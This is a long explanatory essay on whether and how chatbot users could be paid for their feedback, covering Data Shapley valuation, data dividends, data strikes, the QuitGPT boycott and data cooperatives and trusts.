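The $30 figure credits users with the full value of the fix, but the fix also needs the company's model and engineers. If the company counts as a fourth party, a user adds $90 only when the company comes first and that user second, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. Each user's Shapley value is then $7.50, and the company's is $67.50.

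| Reason for paying | Who gets paid | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, based on contribution | All three | $7.50 each, or $30 if the company's part doesn't count |
| Desert, based on effort | All three | 50 cents each, for two minutes at $15 an hour |
| Incentive | One user, or nobody | 50 cents, or nothing if someone would report it anyway |
| Fair share, if the users bargain as one party | All three | $15 each, after an even split with the company |

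The payment also depends on how many people could have reported the fault. With 1,000 possible reporters and the company counted as a party, the users' Shapley values total about 9 cents. If the 1,000 users bargained as one party, an even split would still give them $45 in total, which is why supporters of data labor care so much about users withholding data together.

### Measuring contributions to a large model

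A real model learns from millions of reactions, and nobody knows in advance what each is worth. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a method called Data Shapley, which applies the same averaging to training data:

Value of a contribution = average over all orders of [ V(earlier data plus this contribution) − V(earlier data) ]

V is a score for a model trained on the data in brackets, such as its accuracy on a test. A contribution that never changes the score gets nothing, and two contributions that always have the same effect get the same value. The values add up to the model's total improvement. Removing one contribution and measuring how much the score drops is simpler, but doesn't guarantee that the values add up. In the example, it would value each of the three reports at $0, although together they were worth $90.

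Ghorbani and Zou tried Data Shapley on medical records from UK Biobank, a research database. Removing the patients with the highest values made predictions of cancer worse, and removing those with the lowest improved them. One health center, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that its patients differed from the general population. For example, age strongly predicted the disease overall but not in Nottingham.

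This result makes it awkward to base pay on Data Shapley, because a strict formula would have charged the Nottingham patients even though they provided their records like everyone else. Users with unusual needs could also be charged if a company valued their feedback by how much it helped the average user.

Calculating the exact values is also hopeless for a large model. The company would have to train a separate model on every possible combination of contributors. Nine contributors require 511 training runs, and 300 would require more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers have found several shortcuts:

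- **Sampling.** Ghorbani and Zou average over a random selection of orders and stop adding data once it makes little difference. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and a stand-in for the full model. This still takes many training runs, and data that helps the stand-in may not help the real model as much.
- **Tracking one training run.** Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, estimate how much each example reduces the model's error at every step of training, then add up the results. With enough memory, the fastest version takes about as long as ordinary training. They tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.
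- **Valuing whole datasets.** Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, train one model on each source of preference data and calculate how the combinations would behave. For nine sources, this cuts the number of training runs from 511 to nine.

Tamine and colleagues' method is the closest to user feedback, because its data consists of preferred and rejected answers. They train the original model on each source separately and measure how much each source changes an answer's log-probability. They then add these changes to the answer's log-probability under the original model. The result should be exact under ideal training. In tests on four small models, the error was never more than twice the ordinary variation between repeated training runs. But each source was a large dataset, and the method needs a training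 run for each one. It could help a company divide money among nine organizations, but dividing it among a billion users would take a billion training runs.

If a rating affects a chatbot only through a reward model, a company would also need to trace the rating's influence through both the reward model and the chatbot, which is harder than anything in these experiments.

Contributors' pay would depend on what V measures, and cheaper computing wouldn't settle that choice. At Meta, giving more weight to hearts made users leave more of them but lowered helpfulness scores. Contributors would earn money for those hearts if V counted hearts, but lose money if V measured helpfulness. Tamine and colleagues scored their nine sources with three reward models and found broad agreement, although two sources stood out under one model.

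Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show that minor technical choices can move money between contributors. Data Shapley requires a score for models trained on only a handful of examples, although nobody would use such a model. An analyst could reasonably train it differently or treat it as untrained. One popular software package ignores any group of fewer than five examples by default. Diehl and Wilson also show that a dishonest analyst can search the defensible options for one that favors particular contributors. An AI company calculating its own bill would have a reason to do this, and users couldn't check the result without access to its models and data.

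Data Shapley therefore seems more useful for improving a dataset than for setting wages. It could also inform a negotiation between a company and a few large groups if both sides agreed on V beforehand.

### What a dividend would come to

A simpler approach is to give every user an equal share of a common pool. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend" that would let people share in the wealth created from their data, without saying how to calculate it. For feedback, the sum could be:

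Dividend per user = revenue × share of revenue credited to feedback ÷ number of users

This example uses OpenAI because recent figures are available. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of revenue to credit to feedback, so the shares below are illustrative. The last column assumes that OpenAI pays only people who give explicit feedback, and that they make up 2% of users, in line with the earlier estimate of 1–3%.

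| Assumed share | Total pool per year | Per weekly user | Per user who gives explicit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $0.04 | $2 |
| 1% | $500 million | $0.42 | $21 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $2.08 | $104 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.17 | $208 |

Even if OpenAI attributed all its revenue to feedback, an equal dividend would be only about $42 per person a year. The size of the payment depends much more on who counts as a contributor than on the exact revenue figure. Paying only people who give explicit feedback would multiply each payment by 50, but it would exclude those who give only implicit feedback, which the company may also use.

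The revenue and user numbers behind the table are rough. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If revenue were the same in all four quarters, every figure in the table would be a fifth smaller. The number of users may include some people more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), but more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week.

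Basing the dividend on revenue is also generous to users, because revenue has to cover computing and staff as well. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A dividend based on this year's profits would therefore pay nothing. Users could still argue that their feedback has raised the company's value, but that would justify giving them a stake in the company rather than a cash dividend.

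### Why one person's data lowers the price of another's

The market price of feedback is likely to be even lower than these dividends, because people's data overlaps. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two people whose data is almost identical. A platform would gain $1 from information about each of them. The first person would need 50 cents to make up for the loss of privacy, and the second would need, say, $5.

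The platform can profitably buy the first person's data, which also reveals nearly everything about the second. The second person then has almost no privacy left to protect, so they will sell their own data for almost nothing. That data also reveals the first person, who can no longer demand 50 cents. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing and gains $2, while the two people lose privacy they valued at $5.50.

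Economists call it a data externality when one person's decision to share data affects others who had no say in it. This could easily happen with chatbots. If thousands of people with a rare illness share their conversations, the company can learn a lot about how others with that illness live, including those who opted out.

However, a low price isn't always a sign of waste. If the second person had also valued their privacy at 50 cents, society would have gained from the sale, because the data was worth more to the platform than to the people who owned it. The near-zero price would only have affected how that gain was divided. Most recipe ratings are probably like this. The people who give them lose little privacy, so their strongest complaint about the price is that they don't get a fair share of the gain.

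*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys information about what consumers want and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. The company pays each person only for the difference their own data makes. When the data is anonymous, that payment shrinks toward zero as the number of people grows, and the total paid to everyone stays below a fixed limit. The company's revenue, however, grows in proportion to the number of people.

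Suppose the limit is $1,000 and the company earns $1 per person. With 10,000 people, it earns $10,000 and pays each of them at most 10 cents. With a million people, it earns $1 million and pays each at most a tenth of a cent.

If the company instead keeps each person's identity attached to their data, payments stay above zero however many people take part, because nobody else's data fully reveals one individual's tastes. Feedback that trains a model for everyone is more like the anonymous case, while a record of how one user likes their emails written is more like the identified case, although it is useful mainly for serving that user. Removing names from ratings protects people's privacy, but in this model it also lowers the price of their data.

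Bergemann and colleagues studied consumer prices, and better information about demand can hurt shoppers in ways that better feedback doesn't hurt chatbot users. Their exact results may not carry over, but users' feedback overlaps in the same way. A thousand people can all point out that a database command lacks a condition, as in the $90 example. The price of expert corrections should fall less, because few people can replace a lawyer who knows why a clause is unenforceable.

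Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that cheaper or better products already repay users. Overlap also weakens this argument, which depends on competition. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low price of data and can make people worse off.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) add that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. They conclude that producers of information need to bargain collectively, including over users' records from AI products.

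### What companies pay now

Companies already pay some people for judgments much like those that users give for free, at widely varying rates. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test AI models, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

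This range fits the economics of overlap, because far more people can label text than can assess a tax opinion. It doesn't fit the view that people deserve to be paid for their effort, since reading descriptions of abuse all day is harder on a person than most expert work. Annotators, unlike users, also work on whatever the company needs, when it needs it, so their wages are a poor guide to what a voluntary click is worth. At $15 an hour, a two-second rating would earn 0.8 cents, and a user who rated one answer a week would make about 43 cents a year. That is almost exactly the equal dividend at an assumed share of 1%.

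Some software developers get discounts for sharing data. In 2025 OpenAI offered eligible developers up to a million free tokens (words or parts of words) a day on its larger models if they let it train on that traffic. At GPT-4o's list price, a million tokens were worth between $2.50 and $10, depending on how much of the text the model wrote. Google offers developers a free version of its Gemini service and may use their data from it to improve its products. It doesn't use data from the paid version for this purpose.

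These offers show that a company will pay for data it can't take by default. OpenAI needs developers' agreement before it trains on their traffic, but it uses consumers' chats by default and gives them no discount for leaving the setting on. The value of $2.50 to $10 overstates what the data was worth to OpenAI, because it is a retail price, which is more than OpenAI spent running the model, and because the free tokens may also have attracted customers.

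LMArena's business is built on unpaid judgments. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as a website called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site combines the votes into a public ranking. The researchers turned the project into a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers. In January 2026 LMArena announced an investment that valued it at $1.7 billion. It said its customers were spending at a rate of $30 million a year and visitors were holding 60 million conversations a month.

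Visitors get free use of leading models and a ranking that anyone can consult, but no share in the company. If LMArena had paid them all of that revenue, without deducting any costs, they would have received about 4 cents per conversation. The votes are still valuable to developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, and found that access to such data could greatly improve a model's results there.

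The LMArena example supports the complaint that contributors don't get a fair share better than it supports the argument that people need to be paid to contribute. Millions of people contributed without pay, so LMArena evidently didn't need to pay them. But early visitors were helping a university project, and they might reasonably feel that the terms changed when investors arrived.

### Objections to paying for feedback

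Most people wouldn't bother to claim 42 cents, and sending it to them could cost more than that. A company could take the money off their subscriptions instead, but only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users has a paid subscription. These problems are a serious objection to paying ordinary users individually, but a weaker one to the pool as a whole, because $500 million is a lot of money when it isn't divided.

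One solution is a collective fund that spends the money on things that benefit contributors as a group, such as independent testing of chatbots or better performance in neglected languages. Many European countries set a precedent by charging levies on devices and blank media used to copy music and films. Nobody can track every private copy, so collecting societies divide the levy money by estimate. French law reserves a quarter of it for cultural projects. A fund for feedback would suit the idea of a fair share, but someone who wrote hundreds of detailed corrections would get no more from it than anyone else.

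Payment also attracts people who want the money and don't care about the answers. If a thumbs-up earned one cent, a simple program could click thousands of times a day, and the company would train its models on meaningless ratings. People can automate written feedback too. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model to complete a paid summarizing task.

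Companies can reduce this problem by paying only for feedback that they can check. Many software companies already do this through bug bounties, which reward the first person to report a security flaw. OpenAI's program began in 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000 and excluded complaints about what its models say. In the $90 example, a bounty would pay the first reporter and give the other two nothing, even if they had done as much work. Bounties make sense for database commands, where engineers can confirm the fault, but they wouldn't work for a preference between two styles of writing, because there is no correct answer to check.

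Small payments may reduce the amount of honest feedback users give. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, pairs of Israeli students collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs who received a 1% commission and 219 for those who received 10%. Payment seems to have led the students to treat a good deed as a badly paid job. Users who correct a chatbot to help other people might react the same way to an offer of one cent.

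This effect doesn't always occur. In 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of blood donation and found that 18 of 19 rewards, such as gift cards, had increased donations. Vincent and colleagues argue that people provide better data when they have a stake in the gains. This is plausible but needs testing on AI feedback. A company could compare a small payment, a contribution to a common fund and a thank-you, and measure both the number and the accuracy of the corrections. It would also need to check who responded, because payment can change whose views the model learns from.

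The objection about privacy is harder to answer. An offer of $5 a month for one's conversations matters far more to someone who can't afford a subscription than to a well-paid lawyer. In 2023 thousands of Kenyans lined up to have their eyes scanned by Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, in return for cryptocurrency worth about $50. Kenya's government suspended the project over privacy and security concerns. Discounts for sharing chats could also leave poorer people with less privacy, and because of data externalities, their decisions would expose others like them.

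Banning all payment would protect people from this pressure, but it would also deny them money for data that companies often collect anyway. A better rule would pay for the user's judgment but not for the private material around it. For example, a user could earn a bounty for explaining what was wrong with a command, without handing over the rest of the conversation. Paying everyone an equal dividend, whether or not they shared their chats, would remove the pressure altogether. But it would also remove the incentive to share, so a company would have little commercial reason to offer it unless the law required it or users could collectively withhold their feedback.

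## Data strikes and collective bargaining

Users have a better chance of getting money or fairer terms if they can hold back something the company needs. Data leverage is the influence people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. People can use it lawfully in three ways. They can withhold new data, for example by opting out of training or no longer rating answers. They can delete data the company already holds, where the law or the product's settings allow it. They can also give their data to a rival, which Vincent and Hecht, in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, call conscious data contribution. Some people deliberately corrupt their data instead, but this can be illegal and can make a product worse for everyone who uses it.

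In a data strike, users organize to withhold or delete their data. In a boycott, they stop using the product, so the company loses their business as well as their data.

### Simulated strikes against a movie recommender

The best-known test of data strikes predates chatbots. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes on MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings, mainly using a million ratings from 6,040 people. They removed the ratings of a random group of users, trained a recommender on the rest, and repeated this 250 times for each group size. They then measured how many of the movies each person liked were ranked at the top for that person, counting a movie as liked if the person gave it at least four stars out of five. Strikers still received recommendations, based only on each movie's average rating, while boycotters received none and were scored zero.

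The recommender found 77.4% of the movies people liked when it had everyone's data. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a data strike by the same share cut it only to 76.7%.

A drop of 0.7 points looks trivial. But ranking movies by their average rating would have found about 76%, so personalization was adding only 1.4 points in the first place, and the strike wiped out half of that. Small gains of this kind can be worth a lot of money to a company such as Netflix. The strike did less damage when Vincent and colleagues repeated it on a dataset 20 times larger:

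| Share of personalization's benefit lost in a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The larger dataset contained many people with similar tastes, so the recommender could learn from those who stayed. Most of the 37% loss fell on the strikers, who gave up their personalized recommendations. A strike had to include 77% of users to hurt everyone else as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset.

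When people with something in common strike, the effects fall more heavily on other users like them. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the recommender found 0.38% fewer of the movies that other women liked and 0.09% fewer of those that men liked. This could push the remaining women toward a competitor, but some women might refuse to join a strike that mainly hurts other women.

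Vincent and colleagues consider 30% a realistic turnout, because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28–35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. That seems too optimistic. The surveys counted people who had joined any such campaign, and a strike needs them all to join the same one. At Netflix, 30% would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*

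Small groups of users can have more effect by giving their data to a competitor than by withholding it. *Data Leverage* cites simulations in which about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data. Extra data matters less the more a company already has, which protects a large company from strikes but makes early contributions very useful to a small one.

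### How many people have to coordinate

People can also influence a model by contributing data together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, developed a theory of what happens when a group agrees on how its members will present their own data. The company then trains on a mixture:

Training data = α × the group's data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

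Here α is the share of people who take part, and the critical mass is the smallest α at which the group achieves its goal. When one person acts alone on a large platform, α is close to zero and the effect is almost nil. But in experiments on nearly 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform, Hardt and colleagues found that fewer than 100 coordinated resumes were enough to teach a model the link the group wanted.

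The critical mass depends on how strongly the other votes favor the opposite outcome. Suppose a chatbot's users choose between a flattering answer and a blunt one, and a group that honestly prefers blunt answers agrees to vote at every opportunity. If the group casts a fraction α of all votes and 60% of the other votes favor flattery, flattery's total share is 0.6 × (1 − α), which falls below half once α exceeds one sixth. If only 51% of the other votes favor flattery, the group needs about 2% of all votes.

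A group that coordinated its ratings wouldn't have to be enormous, because few users rate answers. If 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users rate answers, and all do so equally often, about half a million people could supply 2% of the ratings. The company probably wouldn't notice if that many people merely stopped rating. It also decides how to combine the ratings and could discount any that looked coordinated.

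*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov et al., 2024) found that these thresholds also depend on how a company trains its model. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange et al., 2026) studied training with differential privacy, which ensures that a model would come out nearly the same if any one record were missing. The training program limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. In tests on resumes, handwritten digits, photographs and bank records, a group needed more members to succeed when privacy was stronger. Stronger privacy also made the company's model less accurate, which is a drawback for a company that wants to use it to shut out organized users.

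Users can influence a model without gaining bargaining power over the company that owns it. Book fans on TikTok have organized to interact more with work by marginalized authors, which they believed the platform was suppressing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds that a platform built to maximize engagement can benefit from a campaign like this, because the protesters click more.

### Why a strike would do less to a chatbot

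A MovieLens user who goes on strike immediately gets worse recommendations, whereas a chatbot user who stops rating answers loses very little, because they keep the same model as everyone else. But the strikers' own losses made up most of the damage in the larger MovieLens dataset. A chatbot strike would have to work by affecting future models, so the 4.2% loss for other users is the more relevant figure.

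Chatbot developers can also get judgments from sources other than their users. The preferences used in training typically come from paid annotators, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). AI graders and automatic tests supply more of the reward, and developers are learning to manage with fewer human judgments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter model by updating it after every 64 choices between answers and asking about pairs where its reward model was unsure. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. In this setting, a company that lost nine-tenths of its ratings could do as well as before by changing its method.

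Replacing the ratings needn't cost much either. Mercor reported an average rate of $85 an hour for its experts. At that rate and five minutes each, 20,000 judgments would cost about $142,000, which OpenAI earns in roughly a minute and a half. A leading model would need more judgments than this small one, but the cost would have to be far higher before a strike by casual raters looked expensive.

There are two good replies. First, the simulated rater that Asghari and colleagues used was a reward model trained on real human feedback. Their method reduces how many people a company needs to ask, but people still have to supply the original judgments. Second, hired raters don't have the user's task or reasons for wanting it done. A strike by programmers who use a coding agent every day would therefore probably hurt a company more than a strike by people who occasionally rate recipes.

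Even an effective strike would work slowly, because the company would keep its finished models and, unless strikers also had their data deleted, the ratings they had already given. Helping a rival is also harder with chatbot feedback than with movie ratings, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of the answers that users correct.

### Bargaining through an intermediary

A strike is more likely to win concessions if someone can negotiate an end to it. In their 2025 paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues propose that people who produce information appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. The paper focuses mainly on journalists, researchers and creative workers.

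Vincent and colleagues start from the problem that information costs almost nothing to copy. Producers have still earned a living, partly through copyright and partly because readers needed time to find and digest what they published. AI removes much of that effort, and it can extract the substance of an article without copying the wording. Vincent and colleagues predict that producers will then publish less or keep more of their work secret. Most of the gains from what remains public would go to those with the most money to exploit it. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few actors or even one would hold economic power.

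Their solution is a trusted intermediary that pools many people's data and negotiates on their behalf. It could bargain over which uses to allow, what the company must report and how it will pay contributors. The members could own the intermediary, as in a data cooperative, but they wouldn't have to. The paper asks several groups to help:

| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Industries and communities | Pool data in joint ventures, negotiate licenses and block training without a deal |
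| Competition regulators | Confirm that these ventures don't break antitrust law |
| Machine learning researchers | Find better ways to measure what data adds to a model |
| Designers | Build tools that give people control over the use of their data |
| AI safety advocates | Put money and campaigning behind collective bargaining |
| Large technology companies | Accept bargaining in return for better data and more trust |

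RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two of the foundation's own pilots. One created a legal framework for managing recordings of British choirs as training data, and the other is building a tool for news organizations to control who trains AI on their articles. RadicalxChange also wants everyone to have the right to opt out of having an intermediary bargain for them.

The prediction of market failure is mostly theoretical, but producers' bargaining power does depend on their size. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's licensing deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A local newspaper is unlikely to get a meeting, let alone a similar offer, unless it negotiates alongside many others.

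### Whether bargaining suits casual users

Vincent and colleagues want consumers to form joint ventures too, but their argument is less convincing here. They worry that people will stop producing information if they can't earn a return on it, yet chatbot users have given feedback for years without earning anything.

Casual users have less to withhold than newspapers, which can keep their archives behind a paywall until a company agrees to pay. A thumbs-down goes straight to the company's servers under a feedback license, so an intermediary bargaining for users could threaten only to stop future ratings or have old ones deleted. Journalists also have unions, employers and professional associations to speak for them. ChatGPT's users have little in common except the product, and they would disagree about what to ask for, including whether it should refuse more or fewer requests.

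Reports that are worth nothing individually can be valuable together, as the $90 example illustrated, so users still have something to bargain with. Casual users probably shouldn't bargain for money, since even a generous payment could come to less than a dollar a year. They might do better to ask that a rating no longer release the whole conversation, or that the company publish how much weight it gives to ratings. These terms wouldn't require the company to pay anyone, and they would protect someone who rates one answer a year as well as someone who rates hundreds.

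Collective bargaining works better where feedback is scarce and the people who give it are already organized. A bar association could negotiate over lawyers' corrections, and a hospital group buying an AI tool could include terms on its doctors' feedback in the contract.

### Free riding and competition law

If a strike wins better terms for all users, those who ignored it benefit as much as those who joined. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to act in their common interest because each member can leave the effort to others. Organizers can make it easy to take part, for example by asking users to turn off a training setting, which takes only a minute. But a strike that requires almost no sacrifice from participants may also do the company almost no harm. Organizers can also collect pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed. *Data Leverage*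 cites a survey in which 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of some technology in protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so.

Competition law is a bigger obstacle for people who want payment. US antitrust law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price, and its labor exemption mainly protects employees, which users aren't. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Experts who withheld their corrections until an AI company paid more could face a similar claim. A consumer campaign over privacy or military contracts would face less legal risk, because US courts give political boycotts much stronger protection.

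Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbor, a rule stating that certain conduct is lawful. They also suggest that US states might help through Parker immunity, a doctrine that can exempt conduct from federal antitrust law when a state authorizes and supervises it. They acknowledge that collective action could create a "labor cartel". Casual raters seem unlikely to form one, since a company can easily replace them, but a small profession that controlled all the expert feedback in its field might be able to overcharge.

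### The QuitGPT boycott

Boycotts put more pressure on a company than data strikes, but participants have to give up the product, which can be a serious sacrifice. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a reporter who cut the big technology companies out of their life for six weeks. The reporter was miserable, and the companies did not notice.

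Chatbots are easier to leave. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of US card payments, which found that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year and that people see chatbots as interchangeable. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that this gives rivals an opportunity. A boycotter can therefore keep most of the benefits of AI by moving to another company. But because only 2.9% of Americans pay for AI, most boycotters have no subscription to cancel.

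The largest test so far is QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI that began in early 2026. Its organizers objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to US immigration authorities' use of a resume-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the campaign started with about 17,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions.

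It grew quickly at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reports that the campaign recommended privacy-focused chatbots as well as Claude and Gemini. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States jumped 295% and downloads fell 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

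QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The organizers had earlier claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel a $20-a-month subscription, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. If everyone had followed through, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue at its rate in late 2026.

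The boycott brought OpenAI bad publicity and sent some customers to its rivals, but ChatGPT kept growing and reached a billion monthly users in June (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). ChatGPT's market share was already falling weeks before the Pentagon deal (Nolan, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, 2026), which also makes it hard to tell how much business the campaign took away. QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT that June (Caswell, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, 2026).

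QuitGPT was also a partial data strike, since people who left stopped giving OpenAI feedback. Those who moved to Claude or Gemini may have started helping to train a competitor's models, depending on their settings. But removing an app doesn't erase the chats and ratings a company has stored. *Data Leverage* cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

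A campaign that only asked users to opt out of having their data used for training would have trouble showing its members any progress, even if many people took part. Outsiders can estimate uninstalls and subscriptions, but AI companies rarely reveal how many users have opted out.

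## Data cooperatives, trusts and ownership stakes

A data strike lasts only as long as people stay interested. Users who want lasting influence need an organization that can keep records, sign contracts and act on their behalf. The names for such organizations are confusing, because people use one label for different arrangements and different labels for the same one, as ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* points out. It helps to ask who holds the rights, who votes and who owes duties to whom:

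| Type | Who holds the rights | Who votes | Who owes duties to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, who license their data through it | Members, usually with one vote each | Its board must serve the cooperative and follow the members' rules |
| Data trust | Trustees, on behalf of the contributors | Nobody, unless the trust's terms provide for votes | Trustees owe the contributors undivided loyalty |
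| Data union | Members, who authorize it to negotiate | Members, if it is democratic | Its leaders answer to members under its rules |
| Commercial intermediary | Contributors or the company, depending on the contract | Shareholders | Directors owe duties to the company, which owes contributors only what the contract and the law require |

Real organizations don't always fit one row. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* describes a cooperative that gives its members software and technical support and, in the simplest version, is funded by their dues. It doesn't sell data, and the paper compares it to a labor union. Some apps that pay people for their browsing data call themselves data unions, but their users have no vote.

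### How a data trust works

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for a beneficiary. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), propose that users be both settlors and beneficiaries. Users would pool their data rights, and independent trustees would use those rights to negotiate with companies.

Trustees have stricter duties than most company managers. They can take a fee, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries' interests. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to show they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject a proposal by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, under which companies that collect data would accept limited duties of loyalty to their users. They argue that a company that earns money from data can't give its users undivided loyalty while it serves its shareholders.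 By this reasoning, OpenAI could not be the trustee of its own users' feedback.

Some lawyers object that data isn't property and so can't go into a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights. For example, a trustee who manages a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank. The trustee of a feedback trust would hold users' rights to see, move and erase their data.

The bigger legal problem is whether users can hand those rights to someone else. The GDPR lets people appoint a nonprofit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but that provision doesn't mention access, erasure or portability. Delacroix and Lawrence think legislators would have to fill this gap. California already lets residents appoint an agent for some requests, and the nonprofit Consumer Reports runs an app that sends companies requests to delete people's data or stop selling it.

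### A feedback cooperative, step by step

No large cooperative for chatbot feedback exists yet. In a hypothetical one, 2,000 freelance translators who correct chatbots' translations every day could decide to license their corrections together.

1. They join. Each translator buys a $20 share, receives one vote and signs an agreement that lets the cooperative license their corrections.
2. They obtain copies of their feedback from the chatbots they use.
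3. They agree on permitted uses. They might allow a buyer to train translation models, forbid it to identify individual translators, and insist that staff first remove their clients' confidential text.
4. They license the pool. Staff check the corrections, discard duplicates and sign a two-year contract with a developer, which includes a right to inspect how the developer used the data.
5. They share the income. If the license brings in $600,000 and the cooperative spends $250,000 on running costs and saves $50,000, it has $300,000 to distribute. It could divide half of this equally, at $75 each, and the other half according to work. With 100,000 accepted corrections in the pool, each would earn $1.50, so a translator who supplied 200 would receive $375 in total.
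6. They vote on which behavior the data should reward. Some translators want a model to stay close to the original, while others want it to read naturally. If the second group wins, staff mark the more natural version as the better one wherever the two aims conflict.

The sixth step gives contributors a say that no payment scheme offers, but the developer still decides how much the translators' data counts relative to the other rewards used in training, unless the contract covers that too. A cooperative with enough money could train its own reward model on the members' choices and license that instead of the data. This would make it harder for the developer to reinterpret the votes, though it could still give the reward model a low weight.

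### Getting the feedback out of the product

The second step is the weakest, because the developer holds the feedback in its own records. To obtain it, the translators need data portability, their own interface or the developer's agreement.

Portability is the easiest starting point. ChatGPT's export tool has included a file of the user's ratings, and translators in Europe can also rely on the GDPR's right to portability. But a company normally has a month to answer a request, while Delacroix and Lawrence think an efficient trust would need access within milliseconds. They also cite a study where many organizations failed to comply with access requests. Some large ones had never received one, although the right of access had existed for more than fifteen years.

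Even a perfect export of the corrections would be hard for the cooperative to sell. The developer still has the originals and usually a license to use them, and its ban on using its model's answers to develop competing models would deter rivals from buying. The translators could improve their position by turning off training and never pressing the feedback buttons. The developer would then have the data stored but no right to train on it, and the cooperative could sell it that right.

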